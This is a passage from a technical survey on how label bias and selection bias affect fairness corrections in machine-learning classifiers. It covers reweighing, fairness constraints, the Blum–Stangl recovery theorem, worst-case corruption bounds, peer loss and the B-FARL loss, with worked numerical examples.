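Legast and colleagues tried eight corrections that change either the training data or a finished model's predictions. They left out methods that add a fairness term during training, because these can lead a model to pick weaker members of a group over stronger ones. They also left out random selection, which did little harm, and the original Portuguese records, whose pass rates were too unequal.

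In the table, "restores" means the correction brought results close to those of a model trained on fair data; "helps" means it had a mostly positive effect; "no help" means it had a mostly neutral or negative effect; and "harms" means it added significant unfairness. The ratings exclude the most extreme levels of bias.

| Correction | What it does | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
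|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights cases so that group and label are independent | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Massaging | Changes borderline training labels until positive rates match | Helps | Harms | Harms |
| Unawareness | Drops the group column | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | Changes some predictions at random to equalise error rates | No help | No help | No help |
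| Calibrated equalized odds | Gives some people their group's average score | No help | Harms | Harms |
| Reject option, demographic parity | Changes uncertain predictions in the protected group's favour | Restores | Harms | Harms |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | The same, aiming at equal true positive rates | Varies | Varies | Harms |
| Reject option, average odds | The same, aiming at a zero average of the gaps in true and false positive rates | Varies | Varies | No help |

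Massaging changes training labels, and the reject option for demographic parity changes predictions, until positive rates match across groups. This is appropriate when the labels are wrong. Under malicious selection the training labels are correct, so massaging introduces errors into them, and both methods adjust toward a target that selection has distorted. Both ended up discriminating against the other group.

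When self-selection makes the men in the training data unusually well qualified, the model is already too lenient towards men. Massaging and all three reject-option methods can only move decisions in the protected group's favour, so they add to this error. The methods based on equalized odds treat the recorded labels as correct, so they preserve some of the bias in them.

Reweighing did best under selection because it changes a group's odds in the opposite direction to the selection. This result is less settled than the table suggests, since reweighing overcorrected in the experiments by Wick and colleagues. It also did worse than Favier and colleagues expected on artificial data with equal base rates and features generated from the label and group. They suspected that their random forests responded too weakly to the weights, but Legast and colleagues got good results with random forests,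 so the type of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the experiments by Favier and colleagues, the results for adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier against a second model that predicts people's group, matched the theory more closely. It was the best method under label bias but treated one group unfairly under selection.

*Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025), a smaller study by the same team, had already found that the success of reweighing, massaging and unawareness varied with other features of a dataset. The 2026 study could not separate the effects of these features because its datasets differ in size, pass rate and share of men all at once. All of the datasets come from education, so the ratings are weak evidence about lending or medicine.

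### The case for fair test sets

An analyst with only the biased test sets would often have picked the wrong correction. In the STEM course with label bias, the reject-option methods for demographic parity and equal opportunity were the best two on fair data but looked poor on biased data. Massaging, unawareness and equalized-odds post-processing looked good on biased data but lost a lot of accuracy on fair data. Massaging and unawareness still helped overall across datasets and scores.

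With malicious selection in the same course, reweighing and unawareness improved both fairness and accuracy on fair data. On the biased test set, they appeared to reduce accuracy without improving demographic parity, and the models with a demographic parity gap near zero were the unfair ones. Legast and colleagues considered whether analysts could use such patterns, for instance by distrusting a zero gap when they suspect selection, but concluded that scores on biased data do not give enough information to infer a model's behavior on fair data.

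Biased labels can also mislead researchers choosing a data-collection method. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) compares five active-learning algorithms, which choose the cases that annotators should label next. One of them, uncertainty sampling, had the smallest gap in accuracy between men and women when measured against the observed labels, but the largest when measured against the quality those labels were supposed to capture. A test on offensive-language detection showed the same pattern.

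Fair test sets are hard to get. A few datasets contain both a fair and a biased label for each person, and Legast and colleagues recommend making more. They also mention using artificial data, using census records from a period with a different level of bias, and generating extra cases to balance a dataset, but warn that the census records and the extra cases may introduce new biases. Outside research, developers have to rely on the relabelling and representative samples described earlier.

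The "fair" test sets in these experiments are only assumed to be fair. Legast and colleagues argue that their comparisons remain valid even if the original records contain some bias, because they measure how well a model recovers a known starting point. These comparisons can be used to evaluate corrections for an added bias, but they don't show that a model would treat students justly. This caution applies more strongly to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, whose test sets are random samples of datasets such as COMPAS and retain any faults in the originals.

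### Experiments with both biases

Most of these experiments add one bias at a time, and Legast and colleagues leave combinations to future work. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* finds that a group with a fifth of its positive labels wrong is better left out of training, but the evidence is thin and comes from a small joint test. Leaving the group out lowered the equal-opportunity gap in six of eight cases. The change was larger than the variation between runs only for marital status in Adult, where the gap fell by 13 points with a standard deviation of six.

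*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) uses Blum and Stangl's model to add under-representation and label bias to training data while leaving the test data unchanged. Many fair classifiers from standard software packages were highly vulnerable to these biases. Accuracy and fairness remained stable for reweighing, an adaptive version of reweighing, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a classifier under a fairness constraint.

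The selection experiment by Wick and colleagues also included label bias, fixed at a fifth of its scale. They varied only the selection, so the experiment does not test the prediction that the two biases multiply the odds a person needs. The joint test in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* cannot test it either, because it removes people at random.

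## Fairness constraints and reweighting as corrections

A fairness constraint can lead a learner to the best classifier for the fair distribution even when the learner checks the constraint only on biased data. In simulations by Wick and colleagues, enforcing parity raised accuracy on the fair labels. Blum and Stangl proved a stronger result: under their assumptions, a learner constrained to satisfy equal opportunity recovers the best classifier exactly, even when the strength of the biases is unknown.

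### The recovery theorem

Blum and Stangl assume that each group has its own best rule. The two rules accept the same share of their groups and are wrong about each person with the same probability η < 1/2, so the groups have equal base rates. Only the protected group's data are biased, with keep probabilities s₁ and s₀ and flip rate θ⁻, as in their joint model, and θ⁺ is zero.

Let r be the protected group's share of the population (not a base rate, as earlier). The learner has unlimited data and can tell which group a person belongs to. It considers every pair of rules with equal true positive rates on the biased data, and picks the pair that makes the fewest errors there. By Theorem 4.1, that pair is the best one for the fair distribution if

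(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)s₁(1 − 2θ⁻) − ηs₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)s₀ − ηs₁(1 − 2θ⁻)] > 0

If the first inequality fails, the learner rejects everyone in both groups. If the second fails, it accepts everyone.

A small protected group makes the conditions easier to meet, because the other group's unbiased data then dominate. If r is at most a quarter and η is below one third, both inequalities hold for any flip rate below one and any keep probabilities above zero. An unconstrained learner rejects the whole protected group by the time θ⁻ reaches one half.

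### An example with 4,000 people

Suppose that r = 0.25, η = 0.2, s₁ = 0.5, s₀ = 1 and θ⁻ = 0.3, and that the best rule accepts half of each group. The expected counts are:

| Group and side of the best rule | Fair positives | Fair negatives | Recorded positives | Recorded negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other group, accepted | 1,200 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Other group, rejected | 300 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,200 |
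| Protected group, accepted | 400 | 100 | 140 | 160 |
| Protected group, rejected | 100 | 400 | 35 | 415 |

Recorded negatives now outnumber recorded positives even among the protected group's strongest candidates, so an unconstrained learner rejects the whole group:

| Classifier | Errors on recorded data | Errors on fair labels, whole population | Recorded true positive rates (other, protected) |
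|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each group | 795 | 800 | 80%, 80% |
| Best rule for the other group, reject the protected group | 775 | 1,100 | 80%, 0% |
| Reject everyone | 1,675 | 2,000 | 0%, 0% |
| Accept everyone | 2,075 | 2,000 | 100%, 100% |

Rejecting the protected group avoids 20 recorded errors. Under the constraint, the learner could do this only by also rejecting the other group, which would add 900 errors. The net increase is 880 errors, or 0.44 for each of the 2,000 people on the accepted side, which is the value of the first inequality. The value of the second is 0.64, the number of errors that accepting everyone would add per person on the rejected side. Both values are positive, so the constrained learner recovers the best rules.

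### Why the proof works

Removal and flipping affect the protected group's positives at random, so they do not change the share that the best rule accepts. It accepts 400 of the group's 500 fair positives and 140 of the 175 who remain as recorded positives, which is 80% in both cases. The rate in the other group is also 80%, because the two groups' best rules accept equal shares and have equal error rates. The best pair of rules therefore satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data, so the constraint allows the learner to choose it.

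Blum and Stangl then show that no other permitted pair makes fewer recorded errors. Suppose a rule accepts some people whom the best rule rejects, and rejects some whom the best rule accepts. With η = 0.2, four people whom the best rule rejects account for as many fair positives, on average, as one whom it accepts. Rejecting those four and accepting that one leaves the true positive rate unchanged, but the rule now accepts three fewer fair negatives on average. Repeating the exchange lowers the number of errors until the rule differs from the best rule only by rejecting more people or only by accepting more.

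To keep the true positive rates equal, the two groups' rules must then be too strict or too lenient by the same amount. Recorded errors change linearly with that amount, so they are lowest under the best pair of rules, when everyone is rejected, or when everyone is accepted. The two inequalities ensure that the best pair produces fewer recorded errors than either extreme.

### People near the cutoff

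In this model everyone's true chance of being positive is either 1 − η or η, so a cutoff anywhere between those values gives the same decisions. Real applicants have chances in between. Suppose instead that both groups have the same spread of true chances, covering every value from 0 to 1. Equal true positive rates then require the same cutoff t on the true chance in both groups. The learner sets t where recorded positives and recorded negatives balance among people at the cutoff, counting both groups together, which gives

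t = [(1 − r) + rs₀] / [2(1 − r) + r(s₀ + s₁(1 − 2θ⁻))]

With the rates in the example, t is 0.56. Without the constraint, the cutoff would be 0.83 for the protected group and 0.50 for the other. The constraint removes the unequal treatment but leaves the classifier slightly too strict with everyone. If the protected group made up 5% of the population, t would be 0.51.

This also explains the theorem's inequalities, which hold exactly when t is between η and 1 − η, a range that contains nobody in Blum and Stangl's model.

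### When the constraint excludes the best classifier

The constraint helps only if the best classifier satisfies it on the biased data. With unequal base rates, it generally doesn't. If p is the share of a group that the best rule accepts, the rule's true positive rate is

p(1 − η) / [p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η]

With η = 0.2, this is 80% in a group where the rule accepts half the people and 50% in a group where it accepts a fifth of them.

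Undeserved positive labels cause a similar problem. Sharma and Deshpande show that they make the recorded true positive rate a mixture of the fair true and false positive rates. In the earlier dataset, 7.4% of the protected group's recorded positives were fair negatives, so a rule with fair true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% would have a recorded true positive rate of about 76%.

Label flips that depend on merit can even make the constraint harm the protected group. Suppose that 250 of the group's 500 qualified people are outstanding and 250 are borderline, and that the best classifier accepts 95% of the outstanding people and 65% of the borderline ones, or 80% overall. If a biased assessor fails half of the borderline people and none of the outstanding ones, the remaining recorded positives are stronger on average, and the classifier accepts 85% of them. If it accepts 80% of the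 other group's qualified people, it seems to favour the protected group by five points. To satisfy equal opportunity, the learner would have to accept fewer protected applicants or more from the other group.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) simulated the case in which only positives go missing and the model is trained with an equalized-odds constraint. The model had seven parameters, the protected group made up 20% of the population, and the labels were very noisy (η = 0.4). The constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 84% of test cases after training on 300 examples, 94% after 3,000 and 98% after 30,000, averaged over different amounts of missing data. With 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model was closer to the best classifier than the constrained one when 20% or fewer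 of the protected group's positives were missing.

When Akpinar and colleagues made the base rates unequal, more data did not help. In one test, the best rule accepted 50% of the protected group and 80% of the other group. The constrained model, trained on 30,000 examples, agreed with that rule on only 42% of the protected group.

### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with two alternatives. The reweighting they studied gives extra weight to the protected group's recorded positives until that group's ratio of positives to negatives matches the other group's.

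| Intervention | Missing positives only | Wrong labels only | Both biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers if Theorem 4.1's conditions hold | Recovers if Theorem 4.1's conditions hold | Recovers if Theorem 4.1's conditions hold |
| Equalized odds | Recovers under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |

When the data has only one bias, the conditions reduce to the first inequality, with θ⁻ = 0 and s₀ = 1 if the bias is missing positives, or s₁ = s₀ = 1 if it is wrong labels.

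Equalized odds fails under label bias because it also compares false positive rates. The protected group's recorded negatives include qualified people who were wrongly labeled, and the best classifier accepts most of them. In the 4,000-person example, it accepts 160 of the protected group's 575 recorded negatives, or 28%, compared with 20% in the other group. Equalized odds requires these rates to be equal, so it rules out the best classifier.

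Blum and Stangl left demographic parity out of their table because they considered it inadequate under every bias. They give a convincing example for missing cases, in which the features determine the label, half of each group is qualified, and half of the protected group's qualified members are missing from the sample. The best rule then accepts a third of the protected group in the sample and half of the other group, so it violates demographic parity on the biased data.

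For label bias, they say only that demographic parity has "similar limitations", but their own model does not support this. Wrong labels don't change who is in the dataset, so the best rule still accepts the same share of each group and satisfies parity on the biased data. This agrees with the analysis by Favier and colleagues.

The best rule must also beat every other classifier that satisfies parity. In the same population of 4,000, suppose that nobody is missing but θ⁻ is 0.45. The protected group's accepted side now has 220 recorded positives and 280 recorded negatives, so an unconstrained learner rejects the group. Under a parity constraint, it could do so only by rejecting the other group too:

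| Classifier | Errors on recorded data |
|---|---|
| Best rule for each group | 935 |
| Reject everyone | 1,775 |
| Accept everyone | 2,225 |

An exchange argument again rules out the remaining candidates. Rejecting a person from the rejected side and accepting one from the accepted side keeps a group's acceptance rate the same and lowers its recorded errors. Parity therefore recovers the best rule whenever 2rθ⁻(1 − η) < 1 − 2η, which is also the condition for equal opportunity when nobody is missing.

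Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for demographic parity reduce to this one when both keep probabilities are 1. They also state their theorem for missing cases, but their derivation keeps the population's original distribution of features, so it does not show that parity works when the learner checks it on a sample distorted by selection. For that check, an analyst would need a separate, representative sample, like the unlabelled one Wick and colleagues used.

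### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting can fail when two biases cancel out in the overall positive rate. In Blum and Stangl's group of 1,200 people, discussed earlier, half of the 300 qualified people have wrong labels and two thirds of the 900 unqualified people are missing. The recorded positive rate is still a quarter, the same as in the other group, so reweighting changes nothing. On this group's recorded data, the true rule still does no better than rejecting everyone.

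Reweighting fails at a slightly higher flip rate. With θ⁻ = 0.6, 120 qualified people have positive labels and 180 have negative ones. Reweighting now multiplies the positives by 4/3, but their total weight of 160 is still less than 180, so the learner rejects the whole group. An equal-opportunity constraint would recover the true rule here as long as the protected group made up less than five sixths of the population.

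The counterexample works only if the base rate is not one half. If half of each group is qualified, reweighting gives the protected group's recorded positives and negatives equal total weight. The learner then accepts members whose observed chance is above the group's observed positive rate. As shown earlier, that cutoff corresponds to a true chance of 50% under any combination of the two biases. Reweighting would therefore succeed in the 4,000-person example, even though both biases are present.

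### Reweighing as the inverse of selection

The method called reweighing works slightly differently. It makes group and label independent in the weighted data, without treating either group as the reference. Each case with group a and label y gets the weight

P_D(a) × P_D(y) / P_D(a, y)

where P_D is the distribution of the recorded data. Within a group, this multiplies everyone's observed odds by the same factor:

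(recorded odds in the whole dataset) / (recorded odds in the group)

Selection by outcome also multiplies a group's odds by a constant, s₁/s₀. Favier and colleagues conclude that reweighing implicitly assumes a particular kind of selection bias. If the groups' base rates are equal and selection leaves the dataset's overall positive rate unchanged, reweighing reverses the selection exactly.

Malicious selection can meet this condition. In the earlier example, the overall rate stays at 50% even though half of the protected group's qualified people and half of the other group's unqualified people are missing. Reweighing gives the protected group's positives a weight of 1.5 and its negatives 0.75. This doubles the group's odds of a positive label, which selection had halved. The weights also restore the group's mix of features. In the earlier example where selection reduced graduates from 50%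 to 40% of the protected group, they bring the share back to 50%.

If only the protected group's positives are missing, the overall rate falls and reweighing becomes too strict with everyone. The true chances that people need are then as follows, with half of each group qualified and groups of equal size:

| Data | No weights (protected, other) | Reweighing (protected, other) | Matching the other group's rate (protected, other) |
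|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the protected group's positives missing | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| A quarter of the protected group's positives mislabelled | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Matching the other group's rate does better here because the other group's data are correct. If an analyst chose a reference group with biased data, matching would spread that bias to the other group. The exact result for wrong labels also depends on the base rate. For example, if a quarter of each group is qualified and the assessor mislabels half of the protected group's positives, matching leaves the protected group's cutoff at 0.60.

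Favier and colleagues conclude more broadly that selection bias distorts the results of methods that reduce the parity gap during or after training, because these methods don't correct the sample of people. Methods that change the data before training can correct it, if their assumption about the selection is right.

### Reweighting for label bias

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, designed a reweighting method to correct for wrong labels. They assume that the true labels satisfy a known fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, and that a biased person or process has overwritten them. They also assume that, for a given amount of bias, the label probabilities in the recorded data are as close as possible to the true ones. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution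 is from another.

From this assumption they derive

recorded chance of label y ∝ true chance of label y × exp(−λc(x, y))

where c encodes the fairness criterion and λ measures the bias. For demographic parity with one protected group, the formula multiplies the true odds by one constant in that group and by another in the rest of the population. Label bias of this kind changes the odds in the same way as selection bias, which is why weights can undo it.

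This kind of label bias, like missing positives, barely lowers the observed chances of outstanding candidates, so the assessor errs mostly in doubtful cases. Under a constant flip rate, outstanding candidates are mislabeled as often as other qualified people. A single weight may then put one cutoff in the right place, but it can't restore everyone's true odds.

The analyst doesn't need to know λ. Jiang and Nachum start with equal weights, train a classifier and measure how far it violates the criterion. If the protected group's positive rate is too low, they raise the weight of that group's recorded positives, lower the weight of its recorded negatives, and retrain. They repeat this for a set number of rounds. Their method leaves the recorded labels unchanged, which they consider an advantage because the law may treat training on altered labels as using falsified data.

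Their Theorem 1 shows that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the fair labels, but with a different mix of people. If the bias halves the protected group's odds of a positive label, the correct weights are 2/3 for its recorded positives and 1/3 for its recorded negatives. People whose true chance of a positive label is 0.8 then count 1.5 times as much as people whose true chance is 0.2. A flexible model with enough data can still learn both chances, but a simple one would fit people with higher chances better and fit those with lower chances worse.

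The amount of data needed may be very large. Their Theorem 2 gives a bound on the trained model's error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4+2D)), where n is the number of cases and D is the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound would take nearly 17 million times as many cases. The bound improves if the features vary together, because the data then effectively have fewer dimensions.

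Most of the experiments in the paper score classifiers against the recorded labels of datasets such as COMPAS, so they cannot test recovery. One experiment can. Jiang and Nachum took a standard collection of handwritten digits, changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2", and required the classifier to predict "2" about 10% of the time. Accuracy on the correct test labels was:

| Training method | Accuracy |
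|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.85% |
| Altered labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Adjusting predictions after training | 89.79% |
| Penalty for violating the constraint | 94.05% |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 96.16% |

The alteration affected digits at a constant rate, contrary to the paper's bias model, so the method tolerates at least some departure from its assumption. The experiment also gave the method the correct frequency of the digit 2. In hiring or lending, the equivalent would be knowing the rate at which each group deserves a positive label.

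### Other distributions and classifiers

Sharma and Deshpande removed some of Blum and Stangl's assumptions. They first let the chance of error vary from person to person, up to a maximum δ below one half. If base rates are still equal and the best rule still accepts the same share of each group, the two inequalities guarantee recovery with δ in place of η. When the error rate is constant, they proved the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

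For arbitrary distributions, the guarantee is relative to a classifier that can abstain at a penalty of δ per person. The best such classifier abstains when a person's true chance is between δ and 1 − δ. If it satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on, and the two inequalities hold with δ, the constrained learner makes the same decisions about all of them. In the worked example, the inequalities hold with δ = 0.4, so the guarantee covers everyone except people with a true chance between 0.4 and 0.6, who are the hardest to judge.

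Their most general theorem allows any distribution and any class of classifiers, including ones too simple to match the true chances. It requires much more in return:

- The groups have equal base rates.
- The most accurate classifier in the class satisfies equal opportunity on the fair distribution.
- That classifier stays the most accurate under every small distortion of the true chances of a specified form, where ε sets the size of the distortion.
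- The keep probabilities are nearly equal, with s₁ between (1 − ε)s₀ and (1 + ε)s₀.
- Two further inequalities limit the flip rate.

With ε = 0.05, the keep probabilities can differ by at most 5%. If nobody is missing and the protected group is a fifth of the population, the flip rate can be at most 0.25. Covering the loss of half the positives would require an ε of at least 0.5, so the best classifier would have to withstand very large distortions. The theorem allows a group to be severely under-represented if its positives and negatives go missing at nearly the same rate.

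Sharma and Deshpande also consider data affected by the same kind of bias repeatedly. The combined effect has the same mathematical form as a single round, so the ranking within the group stays the same, but the distortion can build up. If each of seven rounds turns 10% of the remaining positive labels negative, fewer than half of the original positive labels remain.

### Worst-case corruption

All these results depend on the bias following a simple pattern. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) asked what any learner can guarantee without that condition. In their model, each record is marked for corruption with probability α. An adversary who knows the population and the learning method can then replace the marked records with anything, including false features, groups and labels.

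They prove that for any learner there is some problem on which, with probability at least one half, the adversary causes both extra error and extra unfairness. If P₀ is the smaller group's share of the population and α is small relative to it, the classifier's error rate exceeds the best achievable by at least α/(1 − α), and its demographic parity gap exceeds the best classifier's by at least

α / [2P₀(1 − P₀)(1 − α)]

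In other problems, the adversary can leave accuracy at its best possible level and still add a parity gap of α/(2P₀), which is harder to notice. With 1% of records open to corruption, the lower bounds in percentage points are:

| Smaller group's share | Extra error | Extra parity gap | Extra gap with no loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 25.8 | 25.0 |

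Konstantinov and Lampert prove similar bounds for equal opportunity, where the harm grows as positives in one group become rarer.

The proof constructs two populations that require different classifiers but differ only in the groups and labels of two rare kinds of people. The adversary adds records of those kinds with the groups and labels swapped, until the two corrupted datasets have the same distribution. A learner cannot distinguish the two populations from this data, so its classifier will be wrong for at least one of them, and more data of the same kind cannot help.

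This is compatible with Blum and Stangl's theorem. In the 4,000-person example, the biases remove or mislabel about 8% of the population, and the constraint still recovers the best rules because the damage falls at random on one group's positives. An adversary who controls 1% of the records can do lasting harm by choosing where to place them. Prejudiced assessors seldom plan their errors to defeat a learning algorithm, so the lower bounds are not forecasts for ordinary data. But an analyst who relies on the recovery theorem has to justify the pattern of bias it assumes, and the recorded data alone seldom provide enough evidence.

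Konstantinov and Lampert also show that, given enough data, two natural methods that weigh accuracy against fairness keep the extra error and unfairness within a constant factor of the lower bounds, whatever the adversary does.

A fairness constraint can give an attacker more influence over a model. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that add cases to the training data. The attacker chooses which cases to add and, in a stronger version, also chooses their labels. Both attacks reduced accuracy more in models trained under equalized odds than in unconstrained ones. The attacker put the extra cases in the smallest group, under its rarest label, where a few records could greatly change the error rate that the model had to equalize.

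## Training losses built on the noise model

One approach changes the training loss so that the classifier with the lowest loss on biased data is also the best one for the fair labels. A fairness constraint, by contrast, keeps the ordinary loss and limits which classifiers the learner may choose. Researchers developed the modified losses for label noise, and Zhang and colleagues then tried to extend them to selection bias.

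One motive for these losses was that a fairness constraint computed on noisy labels can harm even a group whose labels are correct. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) flipped 30% of the women's training labels in each direction in the Adult income data. When they then required equal true positive rates, accuracy for men fell from 80% to 73%, although the men's labels were unchanged. The women recorded as positive now included some whose fair labels were negative. A good classifier rejects these women, which lowers the women's measured true positive rate. A rule shared by both groups can close the resulting gap only by treating positives and negatives more alike. Here the rule accepted nearly everyone, and the men's false positive rate rose from 47% to 84%.

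### Peer loss

Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, proposed a loss that doesn't require an estimate of the flip rates. The name comes from peer prediction, a way of rewarding honest answers when nobody can check the truth, by comparing each person's answer with other people's. For each person i, the learner picks two other people at random, j and k, and pairs the features of j with the label of k:

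peer loss = ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(xⱼ), yₖ)

Here ℓ is an ordinary loss and f is the classifier. The second term measures how well the predictions match unrelated labels, so the peer loss is negative only when the predictions match the labels of their own examples better than chance.

Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people are qualified, and an assessor labels 60% of the qualified people negative (θ⁻ = 0.6, θ⁺ = 0). Counting each error as 1 gives:

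| Classifier | Errors on recorded pairs | Errors on mismatched pairs | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts exactly the qualified | 30% | 50% | −0.20 |
| Rejects everyone | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Accepts everyone | 80% | 80% | 0 |

A learner that minimises ordinary errors rejects the whole group. A learner that minimises peer loss finds the right rule, because random flips weaken the association between predictions and labels by the same factor for every classifier. Liu and Guo prove that, on average,

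peer loss on recorded labels = (1 − θ⁻ − θ⁺) × peer loss on fair labels

The first classifier's peer loss on the fair labels is −0.50, and 0.4 × −0.50 = −0.20. The flip rates must add up to less than one and must not depend on features.

The drawback is that minimising peer loss may not give the most accurate classifier. Liu and Guo show that, for plain errors, it is the same as minimising the balanced error, so the best classifier accepts everyone whose true chance of being positive exceeds the base rate. If half the people are positive, this is also the most accurate classifier. Otherwise, Liu and Guo guarantee only that its error rate is above the lowest achievable by at most the difference between the shares of positives and negatives. That difference is 10 percentage points at a base rate of 45%, but 60 points at a base rate of 20%, which guarantees almost nothing.

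They therefore multiply the subtracted term by a weight, α. If b is the observed positive rate, the learner then accepts people whose observed chance exceeds

1/2 − α(1/2 − b)

Setting α to 0 gives the usual cutoff of one half, and setting it to 1 gives b. To put the cutoff where the true chance is one half, the analyst needs

α = 1 − (1 − θ⁻ − θ⁺)(2π − 1)/(2b − 1)

where π is the fair base rate. With π = 0.25, θ⁻ = 0.25 and θ⁺ = 0.05, b is 0.225 and α is 0.36, which puts the cutoff on the observed chance at 0.40. So the flip rates, which peer loss was meant to avoid, matter again whenever positives and negatives are not equally common. Liu and Guo tuned α on validation data that also had noisy labels. If the criterion is accuracy on those labels, tuning favours the wrong value, because with enough data the most accurate cutoff on noisy labels is always one half.

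Liu and Guo flipped training labels in ten standard datasets and tested small neural networks on the original labels. On German Credit, with θ⁻ = 0.3 and θ⁺ = 0.1, peer loss reached 72.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for an ordinary loss. With both rates at 0.4, the figures were 65.4% and 55.3%. Both are gains, but 70% of the cases belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be about 70% accurate. On an image dataset with θ⁻ = 0.4 and θ⁺ = 0.2, peer loss reached 67.2%, while a correction that used the true flip rates reached 75.5%.

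The choice of ℓ also matters. With the logistic loss, the penalties for the two labels differ by the model's score, so the expected peer loss is minus the covariance between scores and labels. Doubling every score doubles the expected loss, so a model whose scores correlate positively with the labels can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. Liu and Guo's guarantee for general losses assumes a bounded ℓ, which prevents the loss from falling indefinitely.

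### Weighting the groups

If flip rates differ between groups, peer loss shrinks by a different factor in each, and a shared classifier will pay too little attention to the group with the noisier labels. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply each person's peer loss by

1 / (1 − θ⁻ − θ⁺)

using the rates for that person's group. With θ⁻ = 0.25 and θ⁺ = 0.05, the weight is 1/0.7 = 1.43, compared with 1 for a group with correct labels. The weight doesn't change which classifier is best for either group separately. It matters only when the two groups share a rule that cannot fit both.

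Wang and colleagues estimate the flip rates from the noisy data. They train a preliminary model and count a person's label as a probable error if the predicted chance of the opposite label is at least as high as the average among people who have that opposite label. This works only if the preliminary model can separate errors from unusual but correct cases.

They also add a fairness constraint, for which they convert recorded error rates into fair ones:

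fair true positive rate = (1 − θ⁻) × recorded true positive rate + θ⁻ × recorded false positive rate

This formula does not follow from the paper's own noise model. Among 1,000 people, half of them qualified, with the same flip rates of 0.25 and 0.05, a perfect classifier accepts 375 of the 400 recorded positives and 125 of the 600 recorded negatives. The formula puts its true positive rate on the fair labels at 76%, but the actual rate is 100%. The derivation assumes that predictions are independent of the fair label given the recorded label, whereas random flips make them independent of the recorded label given the fair label.

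The method still reduced unfairness in their experiments, measured on unaltered test labels. On Adult with heavy noise in both groups, a standard equalized-odds constraint left a gap of 8.4 percentage points, with an accuracy of 76.1%. Group-weighted peer loss with the true flip rates reduced the gap to 1.2 points, with an accuracy of 77.0%. With estimated flip rates, the gap was 1.7 points and the accuracy was 75.1%.

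Group-weighted peer loss did worse than the standard constraint on the original Adult data, which had no added noise. Its accuracy was 81.2% and its gap was 3.8 points, compared with 83.8% and 0.5 points for the standard constraint. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the extra step of estimating noise, and warn that "correcting" accurate labels could increase inequality.

### Building the B-FARL loss

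Zhang and colleagues call their loss B-FARL, for Bias-Tolerant Fair Regularized Loss. They start from group-weighted peer loss and make two changes.

First, they replace the random mismatched pair with an average. Each person's prediction is compared with a label drawn from the recorded labels of that person's group, and the average penalty is

b ℓ(f(x), 1) + (1 − b) ℓ(f(x), 0)

where b is now the group's observed positive rate. Averaging removes the randomness of the draws.

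Second, they treat the weights as free numbers for the training process to choose. Writing w for the weight on the recorded label and β for the weight on the average penalty, with separate values for each group, the loss for one person is

w ℓ(f(x), y) − β [b ℓ(f(x), 1) + (1 − b) ℓ(f(x), 0)]

In a group with 400 recorded positives and 600 recorded negatives, b = 0.4. If w and β are 1, the loss simplifies to 0.6 × [ℓ(f(x), 1) − ℓ(f(x), 0)] for a recorded positive and 0.4 × [ℓ(f(x), 0) − ℓ(f(x), 1)] for a recorded negative. The positives then have a total weight of 400 × 0.6 = 240, and the negatives have a total weight of 600 × 0.4 = 240. When ℓ just counts errors, B-FARL with equal weights therefore gives the same result as reweighting the group so that its positives and negatives have equal total weight.

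The ratio β/w plays the role of α, and letting it differ between groups is a useful extension. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and the flip rates are θ⁻ = 0.25 and θ⁺ = 0.05 in the protected group, while these rates are swapped in the other group. The required ratio is then 0.36 for the protected group and −1.33 for the other, so no single α can correct both.

### The three-part decomposition

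To explain why the loss should work, Zhang and colleagues rewrite its expected value as a sum of three parts:

1. the average loss on the fair labels;
2. λ times the difference between the two groups' average losses on the recorded labels;
3. a remainder due to wrong labels.

In the published version by Zhang and colleagues, the remainder for each group is the average of

(wθ⁺ − γb) ℓ(f(x), 1) + (wθ⁻ − γ(1 − b)) ℓ(f(x), 0)

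with w = 1/(1 − θ⁻ − θ⁺). The numbers λ and γ come from splitting up the β weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that the best classifier for the fair labels minimises all three parts at once, so minimising B-FARL must lead to it.

That argument has gaps. The second part penalises the best classifier for the assessor's mistakes. A classifier that is perfect on the fair labels makes no recorded errors in a group with correct labels, but it disagrees with 15% of the recorded labels in a group with θ⁻ = 0.25, θ⁺ = 0.05 and half its members qualified. The split is also not unique, because it turns two β weights into three numbers, λ and one γ for each group. An analyst can therefore choose a split with λ = 0, which removes the "fairness" part without changing the loss.

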